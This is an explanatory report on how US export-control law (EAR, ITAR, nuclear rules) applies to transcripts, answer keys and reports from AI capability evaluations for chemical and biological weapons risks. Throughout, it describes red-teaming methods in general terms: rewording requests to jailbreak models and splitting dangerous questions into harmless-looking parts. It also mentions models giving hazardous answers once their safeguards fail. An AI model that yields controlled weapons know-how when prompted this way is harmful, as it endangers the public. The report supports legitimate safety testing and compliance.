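# Export controls on technical information and model outputs from AI capability evaluations

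## Why does export control law reach the testing of AI models?

Export controls are laws that require government permission to send certain goods, software or information to another country or, in some cases, to share them with its citizens. In the United States, they cover technical information and can apply even to a conversation between two colleagues in the same building if one of them is a foreign citizen. In safety testing, developers of large AI models and some governments check whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, and some of the material from those tests may fall under the controls.

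US law can treat a message between two people in the United States as an export. For example, an American tester in San Francisco might question a new model about a dangerous pathogen and send the transcript to a colleague in the same city, a British citizen on a work visa. If the transcript contains controlled information, the law treats her message as an export to the United Kingdom. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives two similar cases, in which an American in Washington sends results to a British citizen in Palo Alto and an American shares prompts with a Canadian in a Manhattan office. Bloomfield teaches law at Fordham University, and Khawam and Schnabel are former State Department lawyers now at the Law Reform Institute.

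### How a capability evaluation runs

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do. For biological weapons, biosecurity specialists usually design the evaluation with "red-teamers", who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They start from the steps someone would have to take to obtain and use a weapon, and write tests for each step.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe several kinds of evaluation that Anthropic runs. Short-answer questions test the model's knowledge of biological weapons. In agentic tasks, the model works through many steps by itself to design biological sequences and draft the accompanying laboratory procedures. Some tasks use a harmless organism as a stand-in so that testers can judge the model's inventiveness without asking for anything dangerous. Testers also hold long conversations with the model about planning and design to see whether its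 help would make an attacker more skilful.

While the test runs, the team records what the model produces and tries to get past its safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse. This is called jailbreaking, and sometimes rewording a request is enough. The team also records how easily the safeguards gave way. If the results are worrying, the developer has to strengthen the safeguards, which can mean passing the findings to another group of engineers. Tests for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks usually happen at the same time.

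An evaluation involves several kinds of material, which differ greatly in how much they reveal. Questions, prompts and answer keys exist before the test begins, and an answer key is already sensitive because it has to contain the right answer. The test produces transcripts of the model's outputs, and scores, reports and descriptions of safeguard failures follow. Nobody could learn how to produce a toxin from a score alone, but someone might from a transcript in which the model correctly explains a production method. The transcripts that matter most to a safety team are those in which the safeguards failed and the model was right, so they are also the most likely to contain information that the government controls.

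Few developers do this work alone. Bloomfield and colleagues name Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights among the contractors that developers engage, along with the British government's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). Outsiders bring specialist knowledge that a software company may lack, and they give a second opinion on a product the company wants to sell. Many of the leading biosecurity experts are citizens of Canada, the United Kingdom or European Union countries. Bloomfield and colleagues cite one example of international collaboration, a paper in *Science* by researchers at American, Swiss and British institutions on weaknesses in the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and related molecules.

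A foreign citizen may thus be involved at almost any stage of the process. For example, a Canadian employee might write the prompts, an American contractor might show a testing protocol to a British member of the developer's staff, or a European academic at an American university might read the final report. Bloomfield and colleagues use these examples to show where the law could apply. They do not estimate how many evaluators are foreign citizens or describe an evaluation that the rules stopped.

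### Two sets of rules

Export controls cover information because it can do the same harm as goods. Congress has told the President to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm American security. A reliable method for producing a pathogen may add as much to that potential as a vial of the pathogen, and if only the vial were controlled, an exporter could easily get around the control by sending the method instead.

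Most of the relevant rules are in two sets of regulations. One, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), covers goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers it. According to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), Congress passed the first comprehensive peacetime controls in 1949 but renewed its export laws only for limited periods. When those laws lapsed, presidents used emergency powers to keep the regulations in force. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the regulations a permanent legal basis.

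The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover the military items on the US Munitions List. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) administers the regulations under an older statute, the Arms Export Control Act.

The EAR controls "technology", broadly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The ITAR controls "technical data", which includes information required to design, develop or produce a defence article. This report calls both "controlled information". In biology, the EAR roughly covers dangerous agents in general, including some proprietary information about producing certain pathogens and toxins, while the ITAR can cover information about agents designed or modified for military purposes. One long test session could produce both kinds of information, and the evaluators would then have to satisfy two agencies.

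The nuclear part of a CBRN evaluation may also fall under the Department of Energy's export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* leaves that department to control technology for producing special nuclear material, which includes weapons-usable uranium and plutonium.

### What counts as an export

How the law treats the San Francisco message depends on three definitions. The first is "foreign person", which for individuals broadly means anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a "green card" holder) or a protected person such as a refugee. The British colleague on a work visa is a foreign person, but if he held a green card, the same message would be an ordinary domestic communication. The State Department's ITAR text, *Purpose and Definitions*, also includes foreign companies, foreign governments and their agencies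 in the term, so a foreign government's testing institute is itself a foreign person, regardless of its staff's nationalities.

A release reveals controlled information to someone. Under both regimes, it can be a written or spoken exchange, or an inspection that lets the person see the information. Talking a colleague through a transcript can be a release even if no file is shared, and so can leaving the transcript open on a shared screen. Under the ITAR, using a password or decryption key to let a foreign person view technical data in readable form is also a release.

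The law deems a release to a foreign person inside the United States an export to that person's country, hence the term "deemed export". The two regimes differ over people who have held more than one nationality. The rule is much older than AI testing, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* lists universities, high-technology research institutions and "bio-chemical firms" among the typical users of licences for such releases.

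Not every export needs a licence, which is a government document that permits a particular export. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that an item can be subject to the EAR without requiring a licence. Whether it requires one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how it will be used. Some information, including much that is already published, is not subject to the EAR at all. Under the ITAR, by contrast, an exporter must have DDTC's approval beforehand unless an exemption applies.

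Whether the tester needs permission to send the transcript to her British colleague can depend on which regulations cover it. If the transcript holds only EAR technology about certain biological agents, sending it to him is an export but quite possibly needs no licence. The United Kingdom belongs to the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinates controls on chemical and biological items, and the EAR require no licence for some biological technology going to its members. If the transcript holds ITAR technical data about a militarised agent, the tester would need DDTC's permission before sending it, because the exemptions for close allies exclude controlled information about biological agents. She may not know which regulations apply until somebody has checked the transcript against the control lists.

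### Penalties, and whether intent matters

Under the EAR, a mistake can bring a civil penalty of up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. The ITAR maximum is higher, at $1,271,078 or twice the transaction value, whichever is greater, according to the State Department's *Department of State 2025 Civil Monetary Penalties Inflationary Adjustment* (2025). Both figures date from January 2025 and still apply. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains that the government shutdown left officials without the October 2025 price data they needed for the usual yearly increase.

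The alternative based on transaction value produces the largest fines. A Bureau official quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* described a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, as the statutory maximum. Evaluation material rarely has a sale price, so the fixed sum probably matters more for a testing team. It applies to each violation, and sending a report to several foreign colleagues may involve several violations.

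Commerce can also revoke a company's licences or bar it from exporting. For a developer with customers around the world, an export ban could hurt more than any fine.

Only wilful violations carry criminal penalties. Under *Penalties*, a section of the 2018 Act in the U.S. Code, an individual faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The Arms Export Control Act sets the same maximum penalties for each violation, according to Stony Brook University's compliance handout *Who Can Be Penalized?*

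The 2018 Act lets Commerce impose a civil fine on a person "for each violation" and sets no general requirement about state of mind. Some violations involve knowledge or intent by definition, such as dealing in an item while knowing that someone has exported it illegally. For others, liability is strict, so a company can be fined for an honest mistake. Good faith may still lower the fine, since the Act allows Commerce to consider culpability and cooperation.

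FedEx sued Commerce after paying $370,000 and later $500,000 to settle charges that it had helped customers export goods without the required licences. In the second case, the Bureau alleged that the company's screening software missed a listed recipient unless the name matched exactly. FedEx argued that Commerce could not hold a company strictly liable for aiding somebody else's violation, but it lost in the D.C. Circuit in July 2022. Congress has barred the ordinary kind of legal challenge to such decisions, so FedEx had to prove that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers, which is very hard to do. The case concerned parcels, but the provision at issue covers aiding any act that the regulations prohibit, including the release of technology without a required licence.

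### The prosecution of John Reece Roth

The best-known criminal case about sharing information inside the United States is that of John Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an authority on plasma, an electrically charged gas. He was also a part-owner of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a small Knoxville company that won an Air Force contract in 2004 to develop plasma devices for controlling the flight of military drones. Roth was a consultant on the project.

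The Sixth Circuit set out the facts in its decision on Roth's appeal, *United States v. Roth* (2011). Roth wanted two graduate students on the project, one American and one Chinese. The company objected to the Chinese student, so the group agreed that the American would handle the controlled data at the company and the Chinese student would work at the university without it. This arrangement did not last, and the Chinese student came to see the project's weekly reports. Roth later proposed an Iranian student to replace the Chinese student. After looking into it, the university's export control officer told Roth that the data was controlled and warned him not to take anything from the current phase of the project on an upcoming lecture trip to China. He went in May 2006 with a paper copy of one weekly report and with electronic files that nobody opened there, and he had the Chinese student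 send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account.

In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth on 17 counts: one of conspiracy, fifteen of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and one of wire fraud. The judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* calls the conviction the first ever for a deemed export. Roth entered prison in 2012, after his appeals failed, and left in February 2015.

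Two of Roth's arguments on appeal matter to anyone who handles test material. He argued that the data were not yet military because the next trials would use a commercially available aircraft. The Sixth Circuit answered that the controls cover every stage of a project whose aim is a defence article. He also argued that the government had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The court ruled that it was enough to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful.

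An AI tester's position differs from Roth's in important ways. Roth was working on a weapons contract that barred foreign nationals from the project, he had signed a document acknowledging the controls, and he had carried material to China. The trial judge also told the jury that a mistake, or a good-faith belief that the conduct was lawful, would not amount to wilfulness. A tester who misjudges a transcript is therefore unlikely to go to prison, though her employer may still be fined. Her own risk would be greater if a compliance officer had told her that the transcript was controlled and she shared it anyway.

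### How the question became public

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their newest models often outperformed human experts on biological tasks, which made testing with outside specialists more urgent. On 27 October OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to run CBRN tests without individual licences. In June 2026 a government order raised the further question of whether giving a foreign national access to a model can itself be an export, in which case a foreign tester may need a licence before using the model at all.

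## Which biological and chemical test material is controlled information?

Checking a transcript against the control lists starts with the ITAR. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, which proposed new munitions list entries for toxic agents in 2015, explained that the EAR, with few exceptions, covers whatever the ITAR does not. A compliance officer who started with the EAR might find a matching entry and stop there, even though the stricter ITAR rules applied.

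Text is controlled on the same terms whether a person or a model wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that both sets of regulations define controlled information by what it enables people to do, not by its source. Neither definition refers to an author, which supports this reading. The article also criticizes the agencies for having given no authoritative guidance on model outputs. Without it, an officer has to apply rules written with blueprints and laboratory stocks in mind.

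### Chemical and biological weapons under the ITAR

Category XIV of the US Munitions List covers toxic agents, the equipment for spreading them and some of the defences against them. The category treats chemistry and biology quite differently. Its current text is on the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations.

For chemistry, the category names the classic weapons: nerve agents such as sarin, blister agents such as sulphur mustard, several incapacitating agents, and the precursors closest to them. It covers these substances whether or not anyone has modified them for military use, so unpublished instructions for making sarin are subject to ITAR. Several of the nerve-agent entries describe a whole chemical family, so a new member of the family proposed by a model would also be a munitions list item. A last entry covers any other chemical warfare agent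 "adapted for use in war", meaning modified or selected to be more effective at causing casualties, degrading equipment, or damaging crops or the environment. The category leaves out some common industrial chemicals, including chlorine, despite their history as weapons.

A laboratory culture of a natural pathogen, however deadly, falls under the EAR. The ITAR applies only if someone has modified the pathogen in one of two ways.

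The first is genetic, and it requires a human-made modification not already observed in nature. People must know or reasonably expect that the modification will help the agent survive in the open, or defeat detection, protective equipment, immunity or standard medical treatment. The organism must also be on the Department of State's list of twelve entries, drawn from the "Tier 1" select agents, the US government's category for the pathogens and toxins most open to deliberate misuse. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016) put the revised category into force.

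The second is physical and covers many more organisms, because it can apply to any agent in the EAR's entries for pathogens, toxins, genetic elements and plant diseases. It applies only if someone has processed the agent into one of four physical forms and the processing is known or reasonably expected to make the agent hardier, easier to disperse or harder to counter.

Neither test depends on why somebody made the change. A vaccine researcher's work could meet the genetic test even if it had no military purpose. The category exempts weakened strains that can no longer cause disease in the species they normally affect, and genetic sequences that cannot produce a working agent.

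All of this describes physical agents. A separate paragraph of the category covers technical data "directly related" to them. It also covers defence services, which broadly means helping a foreign person with a defence article, so an oral briefing can raise the same export-control problem as a document.

A testing team could overlook two further paragraphs of Category XIV. One covers equipment "specially designed" to disperse the agents, so a transcript about delivery may contain technical data even if it doesn't cover how to make the agent. The other covers modelling and simulation tools for designing or using chemical or biological weapons, if the tools were developed under a Defense Department contract or other funding authorisation. A capability evaluation has a different purpose, but software that simulates a weapon to grade a model's plans is similar enough that a team with Defense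 Department funding should check whether the paragraph applies.

### The EAR entries

If nothing in the transcript meets the ITAR tests, the officer turns to the Commerce Control List, the EAR's list of controlled items. Each entry has a five-character code. In the codes that matter here, the letter C marks materials and the letter E marks technology. The eCFR text contains these entries:

| Entry | What it covers |
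|---|---|
| 1C350 | 84 chemicals that can serve as precursors for toxic agents, many with ordinary industrial uses |
| 1C351 | Human and animal pathogens and toxins: 59 entries for viruses, 22 for bacteria, 22 for toxins and 2 for fungi |
| 1C353 | Genetic elements and genetically modified organisms connected with the listed pathogens and toxins |
| 1C354 | Plant pathogens: 6 bacteria, 12 fungi and 2 viruses |
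| 1E001 | Technology for developing or producing these materials, among many others |
| 1E350 | Technology for facilities designed or intended to produce the 1C350 chemicals |
| 1E351 | Technology for disposing of materials in any of the four C entries |

The disposal entry may control unpublished know-how about destroying a dangerous stock, including a model's advice on how to do it. This may surprise a safety team, because such advice seems to reduce a hazard.

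The material entries describe physical things. Entry 1C351 covers a pathogen when it is an isolated live culture and a toxin when it has been isolated or extracted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* excludes toxins that are only contaminants of crops or foodstuffs. A transcript about mould toxins in stored grain is therefore not about a controlled toxin unless it also explains how to isolate one.

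Entry 1C351 applies regardless of quantity or attenuation, which is stricter than the ITAR's approach to weakened strains. This affects tests that use a harmless organism as a stand-in. If the stand-in is not on any list, the pathogen entries do not apply. If it is a weakened laboratory strain of a listed pathogen, the ITAR may not control it, but the EAR still covers both the strain and the technology for producing it.

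1C353 controls any gene specific to a listed virus, but it controls a gene specific to a listed bacterium or fungus only if the gene or its products pose a significant hazard, or if the gene could make another organism more able to cause disease. The viral rule took its present form when the Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023) replaced wording that had referred only to risk.

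The entries change often, so old checklists are unreliable. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) added one toxin to the list and moved ten others, including ricin, down one place, with matching edits to 1E001 and 1E351. When a material is added to a list, the related technology usually becomes controlled too. After adding 24 precursors to 1C350, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that related technology now came under 1E001, 1E350 or 1E351 if it met the terms of those entries. Nearly all of the biological controls, including those on technology, come from the Australia Group's common lists, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), so other members keep similar controls.

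The last two entries to check are 1E355 and 1E607. Entry 1E355 covers technology for producing four toxic industrial chemicals, three of which Category XIV expressly excludes. It matters mainly for countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Entry 1E607 includes technology for tear gases and other riot control agents.

### How the definitions narrow the lists

A transcript is not necessarily controlled just because its subject matches a list entry. The EAR note reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note* applies the control to technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Each of these terms has a definition, and the eCFR's *Technical data* defines the ITAR term "technical data".

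| Term | Definition | Effect on test material |
|---|---|---|
| Technology (EAR) | Information "necessary for" the development, production or use of an item, or for another activity that an entry names | Any form counts, including speech and what a person sees on a screen |
| Technical data (ITAR) | Information "required" to design, develop, produce, manufacture, assemble, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a defence article; also classified information about defence articles, and some software | A longer list of activities than the EAR's biological entries cover |
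| Required (EAR) | Only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions" | Takes out general methods |
| Development | The stages before serial production, such as design, design research, building and testing prototypes, and pilot production | Brings in plans and designs that nobody has carried out |
| Production | All production stages, for example product engineering, manufacture, integration, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance | Brings in advice on checking a batch as well as making it |
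| Use | "Operation, installation (including on-site installation), maintenance (checking), repair, overhaul and refurbishing" | Adds little in biology, where the main entry covers development and production |

The definition of "required" limits the control most. The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrates it with a product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. A manufacturer can reach 399 megahertz with technologies A, B and C, but must add D and E to reach 400. Only D and E are "required", because a manufacturer would also use A, B and C to make the uncontrolled version.

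Pathogens are not listed by a performance level such as megahertz. Under the Bureau's notes, when an entry sets no performance level, the controlled characteristic is whatever the entry describes in its ordinary meaning. For a military aircraft, that characteristic is being "for military use", and any technology peculiar to military use counts, however minor. By the same reasoning, the controlled characteristic of a listed virus is presumably its identity as that virus. Methods for growing cells, keeping equipment sterile or purifying proteins are used with thousands of harmless organisms and correspond to A, B and C. A technique that works only for the listed virus corresponds to D or E. Many steps fall between the two, such as a general method with one setting adjusted for the pathogen, and the officer has to judge whether the adjustment is the valuable part.

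As Bloomfield and colleagues write, the rules could require a licence to send foreign persons information about modifying pathogens or making toxins. But the rules control only the part of this information that meets the "required" test.

Advice on deploying an unmodified natural pathogen is hard to fit under 1E001 unless it also helps somebody develop or produce the agent. The six activities in the definition of "use" suit machinery, and the entries for "use" technology in this part of the list name no pathogen or precursor. The ITAR is broader because its definition of technical data includes operation, but the information must relate to a defence article. Separate EAR rules on weapons-related activities may still apply to the person giving the advice.

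Information about a listed pathogen is therefore not automatically controlled. A model can describe its symptoms, history, natural hosts and treatment at length without revealing what is necessary to produce it. Production information may be too general to be "required", and if it is already public, exclusions may remove it from the regulations altogether. The ITAR also excludes scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, along with "basic marketing information on function or purpose or general system descriptions". An officer who searched transcripts for the names of listed agents would flag a lot of ordinary microbiology, and might miss a production method that a red-teamer had disguised by not naming the organism.

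Suppose a model gives instructions for growing a listed bacterium and then for processing it into a militarised form. Under the Bureau's notes, technology for an EAR-controlled aircraft component stays under the EAR even if the component will go into an ITAR-controlled aircraft. By analogy, the growing instructions remain EAR technology and the processing instructions are ITAR technical data. An officer could separate the two, but a hurried team would probably restrict the whole file under the stricter rules.

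### Five pieces of test material

The following five items cover most of what a testing team produces. Whether a particular colleague may receive each one depends on citizenship, location and the available licences.

A table of bare scores, such as 71 per cent on questions about toxin production, is clearly outside both regimes. That would change only if the row labels carried technical content, for instance by naming each step of a method beside its score, or if the government classified the table. Classified information relating to a defence article is technical data regardless of its technical content.

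A question that restates what one openly available paper says is clearly outside the EAR. It is usually outside the ITAR too, although fewer ways of making information public count under the ITAR. The answer key is more likely to be controlled than the question, because experts who write keys tend to add what the paper left out, such as why a step fails or what a practised worker would do instead, and those additions may never have been published. The status of a question that combines findings from several papers is arguable, because the combination may never have been published either.

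**C: a transcript with non-public production know-how for a listed pathogen.** This is EAR technology under 1E001, clearly so if the know-how works and is peculiar to the pathogen. Bloomfield and colleagues call comparable material, prompts meant to draw out a method for making ricin, "potentially" controlled. Their caution is reasonable because a transcript can contain two sentences of non-public know-how among dozens of pages of textbook method. The officer has to find those sentences and will often need a biologist's help.

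**D. A transcript about militarily modified agents.** Detailed, non-public instructions for making an agent that meets either of the Category XIV tests are clearly ITAR technical data. Discussions of why states once pursued such agents, or of which treaty forbids them, clearly are not. It is less clear whether a transcript is controlled if the model names a promising modification without explaining how to make it. Because the ITAR covers design as well as production, a specific and workable idea may be enough, but a general remark that such modifications are possible probably is not.

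The definition of technical data does not require intent, so test material can probably meet it even if nobody in the test intends to build a weapon. Roth's project, however, was intended for a defence article, and no court appears to have decided how the controls apply to information produced only to prevent its use.

**E. A report that a safeguard failed, without the hazardous answer.** Such a report might say that a certain version of the model gave a full answer about a category of agent after the tester reworded the request. That contains nothing necessary for producing the agent, so it falls fairly clearly outside both definitions.

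A report that includes the successful prompt is harder to classify, because the recipient could enter the prompt and obtain the answer. The prompt works much like a key, and both regimes have special rules for keys. However, the EAR's definition of "access information" covers information that opens encrypted technology or software, such as passwords and decryption keys, and a jailbreak doesn't decrypt anything. Under the text of the rules, a prompt with no technical content of its own is therefore probably not controlled, though an enforcement official could still argue that sending it together with access to the model amounts to sending the answer. Some prompts succeed because the tester wrote half of the method into them, and an officer should treat those like the transcript in C or D.

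### Wrong answers and harmless fragments

A method that does not work is not "necessary for" producing anything, so if a model's answer is wrong throughout, there is a strong argument that it is uncontrolled. More often, most of the steps in a transcript work and one fails, and the working steps may be controlled by themselves. Finding out which steps work could require laboratory experiments that no safety team should carry out. The Law Reform Institute faced the same limit when it tested public models for ITAR technical data. Just Security reports that the institute did not build the items to check the answers and described the results only as likely to qualify.

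In practice, teams should treat a plausible, specific answer as if it were correct. They should also be careful about what they add to it. A reviewer who writes "step ten is wrong, do this instead" in the margin supplies the missing know-how, and the annotated transcript may be controlled even though the original was not. Even from an expert's high mark, a reader can learn that the method can be trusted.

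Red-teamers often break a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts to see whether the model will answer them one by one. Each answer may be true and public even when the combined answer is neither. Bloomfield and colleagues and Just Security both argue that, by combining scattered public facts, a model can create controlled information that appears in no single source.

The megahertz example only partly supports them. Technologies A, B and C stayed outside the definition even when the manufacturer combined them with D and E, which suggests that combining general methods does not make each of them controlled. But choosing the right twelve facts out of thousands and putting them in order can be the hardest part of the work, and the choice may itself be the portion "peculiarly responsible" for success. Whether an assembled protocol is controlled is therefore arguable, and control is more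 likely the more selection and troubleshooting the protocol contains. Splitting it across several emails would not help the sender if one email contained the critical part.

### Genetic sequences as data

Some evaluations have the model design a biological sequence, which appears in the transcript as a string of letters. Entry 1C353 covers "genetic elements", and its examples include chromosomes, genomes and plasmids, whether natural or chemically synthesised. These are physical molecules, so the string is not a genetic element, though it may be technology for producing one.

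There is a good case for treating a genetic sequence as technology. The EAR lists blueprints, formulae and computer-aided design files as forms of technology, and a sequence serves a similar purpose for someone ordering synthetic DNA. 1E001 probably applies to an unpublished sequence that codes for a listed toxin. If the sequence is already in a public database, the exclusion for published information would normally cover it.

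The Bureau has a rule that directly covers the software in this chain. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, an online post by a lawyer, describes the rule as applying to software for DNA synthesisers that can build "functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". The rule mentions the data only as an input. This may mean that the Bureau did not regard sequences as controlled, or that it thought the technology entries already covered them, but neither reading is certain.

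Sequences designed by a model are harder to classify, because nobody knows whether a new sequence works until someone makes it. The ITAR exempts sequences that cannot direct the production of a working agent, and the EAR's entry for bacterial genes depends on whether a gene poses a hazard or affects disease. A testing team can usually only estimate whether a new sequence meets these criteria.

### Agents on no list

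A model might describe an agent that is not on any control list. MIT's *Export Control Human and Animal Materials Pathogens Quick Guide* (2021, revised April 2026) has researchers check the biological entries first for a listed pathogen or toxin and then for a listed genetic element. If they find neither, the material is "EAR99", the residual class for items that the EAR covers but no entry names. EAR99 information usually needs no licence, although embargoes and the rules on weapons-related uses can still require one.

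The second step covers more than a newcomer would expect. In MIT's example, a viral vector (a carrier that laboratories use to deliver genes) falls under 1C353 because it contains a single gene from a listed livestock virus. A new pathogen that a model designed from parts of listed viruses would also fall under 1C353.

A biological agent not derived from a listed one could escape control altogether. Both biological tests in Category XIV begin with organisms or materials that a list already names, so they would not cover an unlisted organism even if it were deliberately modified for military use. Chemistry has a broader entry for agents "adapted for use in war", but biology has no equivalent. Evaluators test models partly because a model might come up with something new, and the lists are least likely to have an entry for the newest biological threats. A transcript describing such a threat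 might be EAR99 and still be the most dangerous file in the company, so a developer has reason to restrict it whatever its classification.

### Nuclear information follows other rules

Nuclear test material may fall under two further regimes that do not use the lists above. The first is the Department of Energy's Part 810 (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations), which governs American assistance to foreign nuclear energy activities, including the transfer of unpublished technology for reactors, uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing. It gives a general authorisation for transferring much of this technology to countries on an approved list, and requires the Secretary of Energy's specific approval for other countries. It can also apply to a foreign national working in the United States.

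"Restricted Data" is a secrecy category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It covers data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on producing special nuclear material, and on using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted without an official having to classify it first. Publication does not by itself end the restriction. On a literal reading, a model's output could be Restricted Data as soon as the model generates it.

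The law is unsettled on whether the Restricted Data category can bind private people who worked from public sources. In 1979 the government obtained a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb, and dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. For a testing team, the main practical difference from the export rules is that even an American colleague may not see Restricted Data without a security clearance and a need to know.

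## When does published or academic information fall outside the controls?

Information that has been published usually falls outside the EAR and the ITAR, because a government gains little by requiring a licence for a page that anyone can read in a library. Both sets of regulations also exclude the results of open academic research. An officer who has found a passage that matches the control lists would check these exclusions next. Publication does not, however, lift the secrecy rules on nuclear weapons data.

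### "Published" information under the EAR

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology is "published" once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The Bureau of Industry and Security's examples include subscriptions that anybody can buy, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. A journal article behind a paywall still counts, because it doesn't matter whether the publisher charges for access. A report that a developer sends to forty partners under a confidentiality agreement is not published, because the partners may not pass it on.

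Under the same section, a manuscript or dataset already counts as published when its author sends it to co-authors, editors, reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, as long as she intends to make it public if a journal or conference accepts it. The recipients may be foreign, so the tester in San Francisco could send her British colleague a draft of a paper they are writing together, even if the same material would otherwise need a licence. But if she plans to cut an appendix of transcripts before submission, the appendix does not qualify, because she does not intend to publish it.

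The EAR still controls two kinds of public file: some encryption software, and files that a machine can use directly to make certain firearms or their main parts. *Published*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, has no such clause for pathogens or toxins, so the EAR's technology controls no longer cover a method for producing a listed pathogen once it is truly public, however dangerous it is.

### Fundamental research

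Section 734.8 excludes the results of "fundamental research" from the EAR. This is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion applies even before publication, provided the researchers intend to publish the results, so a laboratory can discuss a forthcoming paper with a foreign student.

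The EAR does not limit this exclusion to universities, so it can also cover research by a company scientist who is free to publish. However, BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results organisations ordinarily restrict. A result becomes subject to the EAR once a company decides to keep it to itself.

Only the results of the research fall outside the controls, so any controlled material used in it stays controlled. If a developer gives a university team a controlled transcript to study, showing it to a foreign member of the team is still a release, even though the team's findings may fall outside the controls.

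### The ITAR's public domain

The ITAR equivalent is narrower. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* covers information that is published and generally accessible to the public through one of eight channels:

- sales at newsstands and bookstores
- subscriptions open to anyone
- second-class mail, an old American postal category for periodicals
- libraries open to the public
- patents available at any patent office
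- open conferences and exhibitions in the United States
- public release in any form, after the responsible government agency has approved it
- fundamental research at accredited American institutions of higher learning, where the results are ordinarily published

| Point | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Public websites | Named as a form of publication | Not named; release "in any form" counts after government approval |
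| Open conferences | Anywhere | In the United States |
| Drafts sent to editors or co-authors | Published, if the author intends publication | No equivalent channel |
| Fundamental research | Any researcher who is free to publish, including at a company | Accredited American universities and colleges |
| Teaching | Instruction in a catalogue course or its teaching laboratory | General principles commonly taught in schools and universities |

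The treatment of websites matters most because so much of what a model learned came from the internet. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* interprets the definition as including websites with no access controls. This interpretation is sensible, but it is not in the rule's text. An officer who finds the same passage in a journal that anyone can subscribe to has a stronger basis for treating it as public domain than one who finds it only on a blog.

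### Why confidential test results usually fail

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a company's confidential test results generally would not qualify for an exclusion under either regime. The public cannot access an internal transcript, and the company does not intend to publish it. The ITAR's exclusion for university research also does not cover a company's own research.

When a developer publishes a safety report about the same test, even a long one, only the information in the report is excluded from the EAR. The exclusion does not cover the whole project, so the status of the unpublished transcripts behind the report does not change.

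A developer that funds university research is likely to want a say over what the researchers publish, since a paper could reveal a working jailbreak. Under the EAR, a sponsor may check a manuscript for patentable inventions, if this delays publication only temporarily, or for proprietary information that the sponsor supplied. But according to the University of California, research is no longer "fundamental" if the sponsor will consider whether to withhold publication. The ITAR likewise denies the fundamental research exclusion to a university that accepts other restrictions on publishing the results. A contract clause meant to keep dangerous findings out of print can therefore bring the whole project under export controls, including the work of its foreign students.

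Under the EAR, results that stopped qualifying because of publication restrictions qualify again once every restriction has expired or the sponsor has removed it. The ITAR has a narrow exemption that lets American universities share unclassified technical data with foreign employees. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* limits this exemption to genuine, full-time regular employees who live permanently in the United States while employed and are not nationals of a prohibited country. The university must also warn them in writing not to pass the data to other foreign persons. Many graduate students would not meet the employment condition.

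### Can a model trained on public text produce controlled information?

A developer cannot avoid these rules merely by showing that a model learned from public text, because the model's output may not itself be public. A transcript could therefore contain controlled information that no tester typed in.

Models are often trained on more than published information, because developers also use licensed collections and material from hired experts. According to Just Security, some training text may also meet the EAR's test for publication but fail the ITAR's.

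A model's output does not necessarily fall outside the controls, even if every document it was trained on is public. The exclusions cover information that somebody has made available, and a model can derive new information from public sources. It might take one step from a paper, another from a patent and a warning about a common failure from a thesis, and combine them into a working method that no document contains. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that this ability makes the models potentially dangerous and the tests necessary.

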